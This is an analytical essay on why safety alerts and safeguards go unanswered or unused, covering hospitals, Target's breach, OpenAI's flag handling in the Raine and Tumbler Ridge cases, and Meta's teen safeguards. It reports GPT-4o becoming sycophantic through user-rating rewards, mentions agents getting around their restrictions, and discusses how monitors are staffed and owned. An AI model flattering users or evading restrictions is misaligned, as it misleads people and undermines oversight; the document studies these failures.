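*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a randomized trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the group with alerts got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those receiving standard care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment. But only three of the review's 11 studies measured what happened to patients or their care, while the rest measured how well a model could predict sepsis.

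The Michigan study measured the accuracy of Epic's alerts, while the Johns Hopkins study measured what happened after staff responded to TREWS's alerts, so the two studies are weak grounds for calling one tool a failure and the other a success. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, points out that the tools also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they got from hospitals. Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's results to the nurses and doctors who helped design it. That may be right, but Mirugwe also calls the Johns Hopkins study a trial, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

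### Fewer alarms, and whether that is safe

Some alarms have causes that are easy to fix. In San Francisco, a monitor raised 15,296 alarms in six days for one patient's long-standing irregular heartbeat. It raised another 15,433 because the patient's heart rate hovered just above the hospital's limit of 130. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-heartbeat alarms to silent messages.

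Other fixes would apply to a whole unit. In a cardiac unit, 91% of alarms about one sign of poor blood flow to the heart ended within a minute, although doctors count the sign only if it lasts at least that long. A one-minute delay would have prevented nearly all of these interruptions. The hospital had also made some alarms louder than the manufacturer intended. For example, it had set the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, to beep instead of showing the default silent message.

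Some prescribing alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to get nurses to request a suicide assessment. The alert responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general list of health problems, even if the patient was in the hospital for something else. It also gave nurses no way to act on it directly.

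Large reductions in alerts are possible. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one academic hospital's new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers considered clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, made the criteria more selective and cut alerts by 75%, which staff preferred. If all the important alerts survived, about a third of those remaining would have been important. These figures are secondhand and need some caution, because this review credits the well-known range of 49% to 96% for override rates to a different team.

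It is harder to decide which alerts a hospital can safely remove. At Erasmus, van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists about 24 warnings that prescribers often overrode, and found that few could safely be turned off for the whole hospital. A warning that is pointless to a heart specialist may help a surgeon. When van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to each warning, doctors were better informed but overrode more warnings than before.

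Showing that fewer alarms did no harm takes a long time, because the events that matter are rare. In the five San Francisco units, six patients a month had the long episodes of ventricular tachycardia that may need treatment. If new settings caused staff to miss one in ten of these patients, they would miss about seven a year across all five units, and only one or two in a 16-bed unit. A hospital could easily see no harm in a three-month test of one unit even if the new settings were dangerous. It can learn more by finding the alarms in its recordings that the new settings would have silenced, then asking experts which ones needed a response.

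### What carries over to AI monitoring

Like hospitals, AI companies that send flags to staff rely on limited human attention. If reviewers are overloaded, a new monitor takes up their time as well as computing power, leaving less time for flags from older monitors. A company could add an accurate fraud detector, for instance, and end up catching fewer users in distress. It can avoid this by hiring more reviewers or giving urgent flags a separate queue.

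A tool can be live and have almost no effect, so the number of messages a monitor scans is a poor measure of protection. More useful measures include how long staff take to respond and how often a flag leads to action. OpenAI's staff investigated the June 27 alert and let the test continue, which a hospital would have recorded as an override.

The Strom trial is relevant to companies that want to make alerts harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing work is a similar measure, so the company should track how often the rule changes what staff do and how much legitimate work it delays.

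Other lessons from hospitals don't apply as easily to chatbots. Software can act on a chatbot conversation without waiting for a tired person to respond. Hospital software can block orders too, but mistakes there usually do more harm. A patient who needs an antibiotic may not be able to wait three days for it, whereas a chatbot user whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it or look elsewhere. A chatbot company can therefore justify automatic action in more cases, though not when it would cut off someone in a crisis.

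Clinicians also have the patient in front of them. A nurse who hears an alarm for a stopped heart can see that the patient is brushing their teeth, and a doctor may know that someone has taken a drug safely for years. A person reviewing chatbot conversations usually has only the text and can't examine the user, so an AI company has a weaker case than a hospital for claiming that its staff dismissed an alert because they had better information.

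The company has a much better record to work with than a hospital does. A second reviewer can read the same conversation and check whether the first was right to dismiss the flag. The company can also put old conversations with known outcomes into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. A hospital could hardly test its nurses with fake heart alarms, because each one would pull a nurse away from a real patient.

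## The view that nobody owns the tool after it is built

A heart alarm in intensive care reaches the nurse looking after that patient, and a drug warning reaches the doctor placing the order. A new classifier at an AI company has no such recipient until somebody creates the job of receiving its output. On the organizational view, this job tends not to belong to any team.

The researchers who built the classifier get credit for a paper or a prototype, and they have often started another project before the classifier is ready for live use. The product team gets credit for features that people use, so a tool that most users never notice does little for its results, and false alarms bring complaints. Connecting the classifier to the product, tuning it and reviewing what it flags would take someone months, and neither team has committed that time.

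On this view, a classifier can go unused even if nobody opposes it and everyone at the company agrees that it works, costs little and makes few mistakes. Adler describes this situation when he remarks that the signal in the Brooks case was disconnected from OpenAI's safety work.

### The handoff, step by step

Suppose the distress classifier has done well on stored conversations and its builders want to use it to protect real users. They need five things that other people control.

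These safety tools need access to live conversations, which usually means asking the privacy and legal teams for permission. Someone would have to rewrite privacy rules like those of OpenAI's emotional-use study before staff could contact a user, and would have to take the blame if private chats leaked.

The engineers who run the chatbot then have to build the classifier into the software that delivers its replies, and keep it working each time the model changes. They get called at night if it slows the service down, so they have good reason to ask who will maintain it, and a research team that has moved on may have no answer.

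Someone also has to choose the threshold. Researchers can work out how many cases each setting would miss, but how many harmless users the company should bother for each person it helps is a policy decision that needs revisiting. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company was adjusting its thresholds, which requires somebody to look for the misses and have permission to change the setting.

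Next, the company needs staff to answer the flags. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested a simpler kind of warning, OpenAI's online form for reporting harmful replies. In September 2025, its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, asked ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful replies. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small and used a single account, and staff may have read the reports without replying. Still, anyone who reported a real danger this way would have had little sign that a person had seen it.

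Whoever is responsible for a safety tool needs the authority to stop a conversation, a research run or a product launch. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o, the model Adam used, before its launch in May 2024, and that Sam Altman personally overruled them. If that is right, the staff were responsible for the testing but could not delay the launch.

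A tool can fail to get through these steps even if every team is willing. Suppose each of the five teams is busy and has an 80% chance of doing its part this year. If those chances are independent, all five will deliver about 33% of the time. Now suppose the tool has an owner who goes back to any team that didn't deliver, and each second request also has an 80% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and all five succeed about 82% of the time, without extra money or better technology.

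### Deciding to use a tool and using it

Workplace psychologists encountered this problem long before AI companies did. Klein and Knight distinguish adopting an innovation, which is deciding to use it, from implementing it, the period when people ideally become skilled and consistent users. A hospital that signs a contract for a warning system has adopted it, but has implemented it only when its doctors use the warnings well.

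Klein and Sorra (1996), in *The challenge of innovation implementation*, proposed that two factors determine how well and how consistently people use an innovation. The first is the climate for implementation, meaning how far the intended users feel that their organization expects, supports and rewards its use. The second is how well the innovation fits those users' values.

The intended users of a distress classifier are the staff who read its flags and the engineers who maintain it, not the people chatting. The climate is strong if reviewers have training and enough time, if a manager asks about missed cases, and if good work on flags counts toward promotion. The fit is poor if reviewers feel that reading private chats is spying, even if the company trains them well. A strong or weak climate combined with a good or poor fit gives four likely outcomes.

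| | The work fits the reviewers' values | The work conflicts with their values |
|---|---|---|
| Strong climate | They read flags carefully and report faults in the tool | They clear the queue because they have to |
| Weak climate | A few volunteers read flags when they have time | They ignore the flags |

The missing-owner argument mostly concerns volunteers. Many people at AI companies care about users in distress, so their values may suit the work well, but a service that depends on volunteers' spare time stops when they get busy or leave.

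In *Implementing computer technology*, Holahan, Aronson and colleagues tested the model in 69 schools that were bringing computers into science teaching, and found strong support for it. But a comparison between schools can't fully separate cause from effect, because teachers may feel better supported when their computers work well. The finding also may not apply to an AI company's reviewers, who are very different from schoolteachers.

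The theory starts after an organization has decided to use an innovation, so it can help explain why staff neglect a safety monitor that is already running. It is much less useful for explaining why nobody ever decided to connect a classifier.

### What responsible-AI staff report

Many technology companies employ people to get ethical safeguards into their products. This work, often called responsible AI, covers fairness and accountability as well as safety tools. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about how their companies' culture and structure affected this work. They mapped the structures that helped or hindered it, the structures practitioners wanted, and the steps needed to get there. On their account, good intentions and good tools need organizational support, including clear lines of responsibility.

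*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), another qualitative study, found that companies' policies, practices and results did not match one another. Ethics workers had little formal power, so they relied on personal influence in workplaces that put products and performance metrics first. The study calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their work with little help from their companies. Raising problems this way often put them at high personal risk, and the risk could be greater for people from marginalized backgrounds.

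A safeguard that depends on one persuasive employee fits the idea of a tool without an owner. It can disappear when that person changes jobs, without anyone deciding to drop it.

Both studies rely on interviews with people who do this work, and a product manager might describe the same events differently. For example, an ethics worker may see a reasonable objection, such as too many false alarms, as a lack of support. Interviews can show how a safeguard gets stuck, but not what share of safeguards do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* also identifies insufficient support from leaders as a cause and concludes that companies have to deal with questions of power, which makes the lack of an owner look less like an oversight.

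### Target's unanswered alerts

In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. Target had a tool from the security company FireEye that detected part of the attack as it happened. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, gives a timeline of the events.

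| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around November 28 | Target's antivirus software detected suspicious behavior on a server |
| November 30 | The thieves installed software on that server to move stolen data out, and FireEye's tool raised urgent alerts |
| December 2 | The software began sending data out of Target's network |
| Around midnight on December 2 | The thieves updated the software twice, which set off more alerts |
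| December 12 | The US Department of Justice told Target about the theft |

Target's security team did not react to the alerts. FireEye's tool could also delete malware automatically, but the team had not allowed this. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) blames the company's incident response and quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek report that both sets of alerts came before any card data left the network. The Senate staff's dates support this only for the first set, but by those dates Target would still have had about two days to act.

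Target, often cited as a company that ignored its own alarms, is a weak example of a tool with no owner. It had a security team whose job was to answer these alerts, and in September an assessor had certified that the company met the card industry's security standards. The Senate staff suggest the team might not have responded because the alert carried only the generic name "malware.binary", which could have looked like a false positive if the tool went off often. Their report gives no figure for how often it did, so outsiders can't tell whether the team had learned to distrust it.

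Target's decision to leave automatic deletion off mattered just as much. There are good reasons to leave it off, because it could mistakenly delete a program that the shops need during the Christmas season. But with it off, Target's protection depended entirely on someone reading the alerts.

### Adam Raine's flagged messages

The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week for self-harm in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025, but never stopped a conversation.

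OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, Bloomberg Law reports. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also said he had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. OpenAI also argues in the filing that he misused the product. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context. These points concern the cause of his death and the wider record, not who, if anyone, received the scores.

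OpenAI's August 2025 description of its safeguards, published four months after Adam died, is better evidence about ownership. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, a small trained team read the conversation. The team could ban the account, and the company might refer an imminent threat to the police. For users at risk of suicide, OpenAI described supportive replies, helpline numbers and automatic blocking of replies that its classifiers flagged as unsafe. It did not mention a team for these users, and it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

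Flags about self-harm may therefore have had no human owner, while flags about violence toward others did. A human check would have been especially useful for someone like Adam, because OpenAI acknowledged on the same page that the model's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations.

However, part of what happened may have been policy. The complaint alleges that just before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. If so, somebody had considered the question and decided that the chatbot should keep talking. A reasonable argument for that decision is that ending the chat could leave a suicidal person alone, but this does not explain why no staff member would see the flags, since staff could have reviewed them while the conversation went on.

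### The account in Tumbler Ridge

Before OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account, reviewers considered both whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules required for a referral.

People inside the company were more divided than the letter suggests. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged leaders to contact the police. The leaders decided against it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a more serious accusation, that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert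 the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that the government of British Columbia is also suing and argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's software flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and the company banned it without telling the police | Established, and OpenAI confirms it |
| Some employees urged leaders to alert the police | The Wall Street Journal reports it from unnamed sources |
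| The global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police | Plaintiffs allege it, and OpenAI denies it |
| One call to the police could have prevented the shooting | The government of British Columbia alleges it |

The last claim is hard to judge. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had already visited the account owner's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have led them to do more, or it might have added little to what they knew.

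Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. Many people write about violence and never hurt anyone, and OpenAI said it has to weigh the danger against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. According to O'Leary, the company has since loosened its criteria because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time.

The tool in this case had an owner. Software raised the flag, trained staff read it, and the company acted within its rules. But the employees who wanted to call the police apparently lacked the authority to do it themselves. If the plaintiffs are right, the people who stopped them handled the company's public and political relations, and the problem would be who had the authority to decide.

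Two other gaps came after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the same person's second ChatGPT account only after the police released the suspect's name. A company can also assign every internal job and still have nobody outside ready to receive a warning. In the letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

### A missing owner or a missing budget

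A chief executive can name an owner for a tool in a single email, so if the tool still has no owner after employees have pointed this out, the omission starts to look deliberate.

Organizations may leave a tool without an owner because an owner needs staff, which cost money. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 800 million in 2025. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which would be about 1.2 million people. If a reviewer can check 80 people a day, or 400 in a working week, the company would need 3,000 reviewers to check each person once, even if the classifier made no mistakes. Someone who took over this tool without a budget could not get the flagged cases reviewed.

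However, even if reviewing everybody is too expensive, the company could check only the most worrying 1%, and 30 reviewers could handle those 12,000 cases. The size of the whole problem therefore doesn't excuse a company for having neither an owner nor a small team.

The message board in the Hugging Face case is better evidence that a lack of ownership can do harm by itself. It is hard to see how OpenAI saved money or gained customers by leaving the leaders of the July 5 response unaware of the board. For one salary, OpenAI could have employed someone to collect every report of agents getting around their restrictions, and that person could have told the leaders about the board.

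Assigning an owner helps much less if the owner has no power. The workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* were responsible for improving their companies' products, but they could rarely insist on anything. A team that can only recommend a pause competes with every other team's recommendations, and more people usually support keeping the launch date. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts avoids this problem by letting the person who responds to the alert end the experiment.

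Authority doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The on-call staff who handled the June 27 alert might have let the run continue even if they had had full authority to end it.

### Evidence that would isolate ownership

To find out what ownership does by itself, a company would have to change who is responsible while keeping the tool, the threshold and the staff hours the same. It could run the same monitor on all its research projects and divide them at random into three groups. In the first group, alerts would go to a shared inbox. In the second, a named person would receive them and could recommend a pause. In the third, the named person could order a pause.

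The company could then compare how long alerts went unanswered and how often staff stopped a run that later proved dangerous. If the second group did much better than the first, naming an owner would have helped on its own. If only the third group improved, the owner's authority would be the important part. If the owners in both groups spent most of their time asking for reviewers they never got, a lack of money would be the better explanation. Dangerous runs are rare, so the company would probably have to plant simulated ones to get an answer within a year.

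Companies' internal messages are the best evidence for past cases. If nobody owned the tool, the messages should show people asking who handles it and getting no answer or being referred to another team. If executives turned the tool down, there should be a proposal, a cost estimate and a refusal. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records, but executives who expect to be sued may avoid putting a refusal in writing. So although a written refusal would be strong evidence of a deliberate choice, the lack of one would be only weak evidence that nobody made that choice.

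## The view that growth and revenue win

School districts suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, believe they have found written refusals of this kind. Their brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), quotes internal documents about safeguards that employees proposed and leaders delayed, weakened or rejected. One message describes a safeguard for teenagers as "scrapped due to growth concerns".

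Former staff, whistleblowers and plaintiffs see such decisions as typical. They argue that companies leave working tools off because the tools would reduce a product's use, cut its revenue or delay its launch.

This view overlaps with the cost argument, since lost users are one of the costs of a safety tool. But the company loses the revenue from those users, while users and their families suffer most of the harm the tool would prevent. Suppose a tool would prevent $10 million of harm and cost $2 million in revenue. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost trust, it comes out $1 million ahead by leaving the tool off.

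### How a bonus can crowd out safety work

Safety work can suffer even if everyone at a company cares about preventing harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

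In a simple version of the economists' model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker's pay is:

pay = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured result

The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximize pay minus the personal burden of the total effort. An hour of work is equally burdensome on any task, but only the measured task raises pay. The worker therefore puts all effort into the measured task whenever the bonus rate is above zero.

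Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary and divide it among tasks as the employer asks. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even though a bonus would make people work harder.

Suppose an engineer at a chatbot company will work 40 hours a week for a salary. The manager asks for 30 hours on features that increase daily use and 10 on keeping the distress classifier accurate. An hour on features is worth $100 to the company, and an hour on the classifier is worth $300 because of the harm it prevents. The company then adds a bonus for increasing daily use.

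| Per week | Salary only | Salary and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on features | 30 | 45 |
| Hours on the classifier | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the features | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Value of the classifier work | $3,000 | $0 |
| Total value, before pay | $6,000 | $4,500 |

The bonus would look like a success in the company's figures for daily use, because nobody measures the harm. Real engineers care about more than their bonus, so some would keep working on the classifier. The model's more general result, which allows for this, is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's time.

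Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a more stable salary. Technology companies do something similar when they separate growth and safety teams. This stops the two tasks from competing for one person's time, but it doesn't help if the safety tool reduces use of the product. The growth team then has a reason to oppose the tool, and somebody senior has to choose between the teams.

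The model also implies that an employer who valued safety highly would avoid large bonuses for growth. The model can therefore explain neglect as the result of badly designed rewards, whereas whistleblowers usually accuse leaders of caring too little about safety.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

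OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

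| Check before the release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the update because users had responded favorably, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". On April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

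*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said users of the new version were more likely to return daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the model was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking, and had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem.

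The release fits the economists' model well. OpenAI had numbers for user preferences and return visits, but only an impression from the testers. It also had research on emotional reliance, the subject of its emotional-use classifiers, but had not made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had little data from live use to support the testers.

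The evidence that OpenAI knowingly put growth ahead of safety is weaker. OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful, and people do return to useful products as well as to flattering ones. Nobody had measured how sycophantic the model was, so OpenAI's leaders had no clear finding of harm to overrule. However, Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

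The quick reversal does not prove that OpenAI put safety ahead of growth, because its most vocal users hated the update and a company that cared only about growth might also have withdrawn it. OpenAI's choice of replacement is better evidence of its priorities. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back to a version from late March that Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in math, science and coding.

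In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. In October, Nick Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These events show strong pressure to grow, but they don't show that OpenAI removed a particular safeguard because of it.

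### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook prepared temporary safeguards, which staff called "break the glass" measures, for the US presidential election of November 3, 2020. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, an NPR investigation based partly on internal documents, describes what happened to several of them.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
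| Limit each person to 100 group invitations a day | Facebook lowered the limit to 30 after the election and kept it |
| Show people fewer posts that software predicted might break rules on violence, incitement and hate | Facebook scaled this back after the election |
| Slow the spread of political posts passed along by chains of people | Facebook declined to make this permanent, according to a former employee |
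| Stop recommending political groups | Facebook kept the rule, but it often failed in practice |

In early December 2020, Facebook disbanded the team that worked on political misinformation and elections. On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol, and Facebook hurried to restore many of the measures it had turned off.

Frances Haugen, a product manager on the disbanded team, later gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Haugen and other former employees say that Facebook removed the measures too soon and resisted changes that would slow its growth. An internal report from March 2021 acknowledged that Facebook had "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection".

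In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Facebook's vice president of integrity, Rosen, calls it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company handled one part of a much larger plan. Rosen writes that Facebook turned off some measures gradually, as warning signs such as the number of reported posts fell back to earlier levels, and left many others in place through the inauguration on January 20.

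The timing gives Facebook a partial defense. The first group called Stop the Steal, which spread the false claim that Trump had won, gained more than 360,000 members before Facebook banned it on November 5. Related groups also kept growing under the stricter invitation limit. Facebook removed other measures later, so their removal can't explain this early growth, though keeping them might have slowed what came afterwards.

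Making some measures temporary was also sound, because a filter becomes less precise as the harm gets rarer. A filter with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 81% if 5% of posts incited violence during a crisis. If that share then fell to 0.5%, its precision would drop to about 29%, and most of the posts it suppressed would be legitimate speech.

The dispute depends partly on whether the danger had really fallen by December. Facebook judged this by signals such as the number of posts users reported. But its internal report concluded that the company had focused on removing individual groups and missed the coordinated movement behind them. User reports of individual posts could have returned to normal while that movement was still growing.

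Facebook failed to stop recommending political groups mostly because of how it maintained and loaded its list of them. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that Facebook updated the list constantly, but some recommendation systems loaded the new version only every 24 to 48 hours. Facebook also dropped groups from the list after seven days without posts that its software classified as political. Nearly 90% of the unwanted recommendations that staff counted came from groups moving on and off the list. Facebook's leaders had approved ending these recommendations, so a desire for growth is a poor explanation for the loading delay. It might explain the seven-day rule, but so might a desire to avoid restricting groups that had stopped discussing politics.

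### Ranking changes and who limited them

On Facebook, a "deep reshare" is a post that reaches users through a chain of people who may not know the original author. In April 2019, a data scientist at the company estimated that limiting deep reshares would reduce political misinformation by 25% for links and by about half for photos. Nearly half the views of a doctored video that made the politician Nancy Pelosi sound drunk came from deep reshares.

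The integrity staff who wanted a permanent limit did not get one. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the measure was too blunt because it also reduced harmless posts, so the company used it sparingly. Michigan Public gives no figure for how much less people would have used Facebook under a permanent limit, so it is hard to tell whether Stone's reason or growth mattered more. Rosen points out that, starting in late 2019, Facebook phased out some models that had promoted political posts based on how likely people were to share them, and that this change was still in place two years later.

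The school districts' evidence about Instagram is more direct. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that it was "generally pretty difficult to make safety changes that might impact growth". Another former employee testified that colleagues laughed at a proposal to show posts in chronological order, because it would lower engagement.

The districts' brief also cites a rule for approving changes to Instagram's ranking, under which a change could worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The districts treat this as evidence that Meta protected teenagers less. The higher limit could also be a statistical allowance, because results for a smaller group vary more by chance. The brief does not quote Meta's reason for the rule.

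### Hidden like counts on Instagram

In 2019, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, announced a test that hid how many likes each post had. Meta's researchers found that hiding likes made users compare themselves with others less often, and one employee called it a rare change that could help almost everyone.

According to the brief, it also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. The revenue loss is $100 million for every $10 billion, and the drop in time spent is about ten seconds a day for someone who uses Instagram for an hour a day.

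Meta shelved the change in 2020. The following year it released hidden likes as a setting that users had to find and turn on. Only 3.48% of young users did so between January 2023 and March 2025.

The districts say Meta dropped the default because it hurt the business, citing an internal message that called it "pretty negative to FB metrics". But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that he was "unconvinced" a full release would be positive, and another message mentioned a need for stronger evidence. The brief describes the benefit as statistically significant, which means it was unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have been small. So Meta could reasonably have doubted that the benefit was worth the lost revenue.

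Members of Meta's safety teams complained that "the bar for well-being" was too high for any project to meet. If they were right, growth affected the decision by way of the standard of proof. A company that demands near-certainty about a safeguard's benefits but accepts ordinary estimates of lost revenue will reject many good safeguards.

### Private accounts for teenagers

The most detailed record is of a proposal to make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would keep strangers from seeing their posts and limit unwanted contact. The dates and figures below come from the districts' brief, which cites Meta's documents and employees' testimony.

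| Date | What happened, according to the brief |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | A Meta researcher recommended private accounts for all teenagers, with limits on messages from strangers |
| April 2020 | Meta told its well-being researchers that it would not create the new default settings |
| August 2020 | The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching, and the growth team recommended waiting |
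| 2021 | Meta limited messages from adults and preselected the private option for new users under 16 |
| Late 2024 | Meta extended private defaults to all teenagers' accounts |

The growth team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year if it made the full change. Meta also estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. Over a year, that is about 1,300 unwanted interactions prevented for each teenage user lost.

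That ratio needs some caution because "unwanted" may cover spam as well as sexual messages, although the brief describes a year's total as contacts between adults and minors. Some employees also doubted that the change would do much good, and one complained that the 2021 version badly hurt teenagers' use of Instagram and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". The researchers who had favored the change wrote a note in April 2020 arguing that strict settings would keep new users from forming good connections with strangers. However, the districts allege that leaders had asked the researchers to justify a decision already made.

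Even so, growth explains the August 2020 decision better than the other explanations. The safeguard needed no classifier, so false alarms were not the problem. Several teams wanted it, and staff had proposed it to leaders who could approve it, so it did not lack support or an owner. Only the growth team objected, and later internal messages give growth as the reason for the refusal. But plaintiffs chose these messages, and a fuller record might show that the leaders had other concerns.

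### Other tools in the filings

Meta did release several tools for teenagers, but as settings that were off until somebody turned them on.

| Tool | Share of users who turned it on, according to the brief |
|---|---|
| Take a Break, which suggests stopping after 20 minutes | 0.45% |
| Quiet Mode, which limits notifications | 0.26% of Instagram users |
| Parental supervision on Instagram | 0.38% of young users |
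| Parental supervision on Facebook | 0.15% of young users |

Meta's own research had found that most people did not know about the tools or look for them in the settings, so low figures like these don't show that teenagers or parents rejected them. The company could have learned more by turning a tool on for a random group and counting how many people switched it off. The Take a Break team wanted to test its feature as a default for new teenage users, but leaders considered this a "one-way door" because removing such a feature later would look bad. Fear of criticism can therefore discourage a company from testing a safeguard.

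Meta's researchers also worked on a classifier for posts likely to make people feel worse about their appearance, so that Instagram could avoid recommending them to vulnerable users. They found that such posts made up 57% of the recommendations that a tenth of teenagers saw on one part of Instagram. A former employee testified that Mosseri did not approve the project and that two people who had worked on it quit. The brief does not give the classifier's error rate, so it is unclear whether it was ready for live use. In a footnote, the districts say they mention the project as evidence of what Meta knew, and do not ask the court to hold Meta liable for failing to remove such posts.

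In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom favored a ban. Zuckerberg allowed the filters again in May 2020, though Instagram would not promote them in its gallery. An internal paper listed the effect on growth among the main considerations. One executive wrote to Zuckerberg that lifting the ban was the wrong call given the risks to teenage girls.

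The brief also alleges that Meta built an age-verification tool for an Arkansas law and paused it when the law changed.

Another allegation from the lawsuits is easier to explain without growth. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), Meta's software did not automatically delete posts glorifying self-harm unless its confidence that they broke the rules was at least 94%. A company might choose a similar threshold to avoid deleting posts from people describing their recovery. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, also reports that Meta did not automatically delete some posts about eating disorders or child sexual abuse even when the software's confidence was 100%. Concern about false alarms explains this less well, although a classifier can have complete confidence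 and still be wrong. The account also lacks an important detail, which is whether staff promptly reviewed those posts.

### What the courts have decided

Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that Meta opposed unsealing the documents. In a related case brought by 29 states, the company argued that social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis, that the science is uncertain, and that the states could not show its platforms cause addiction.

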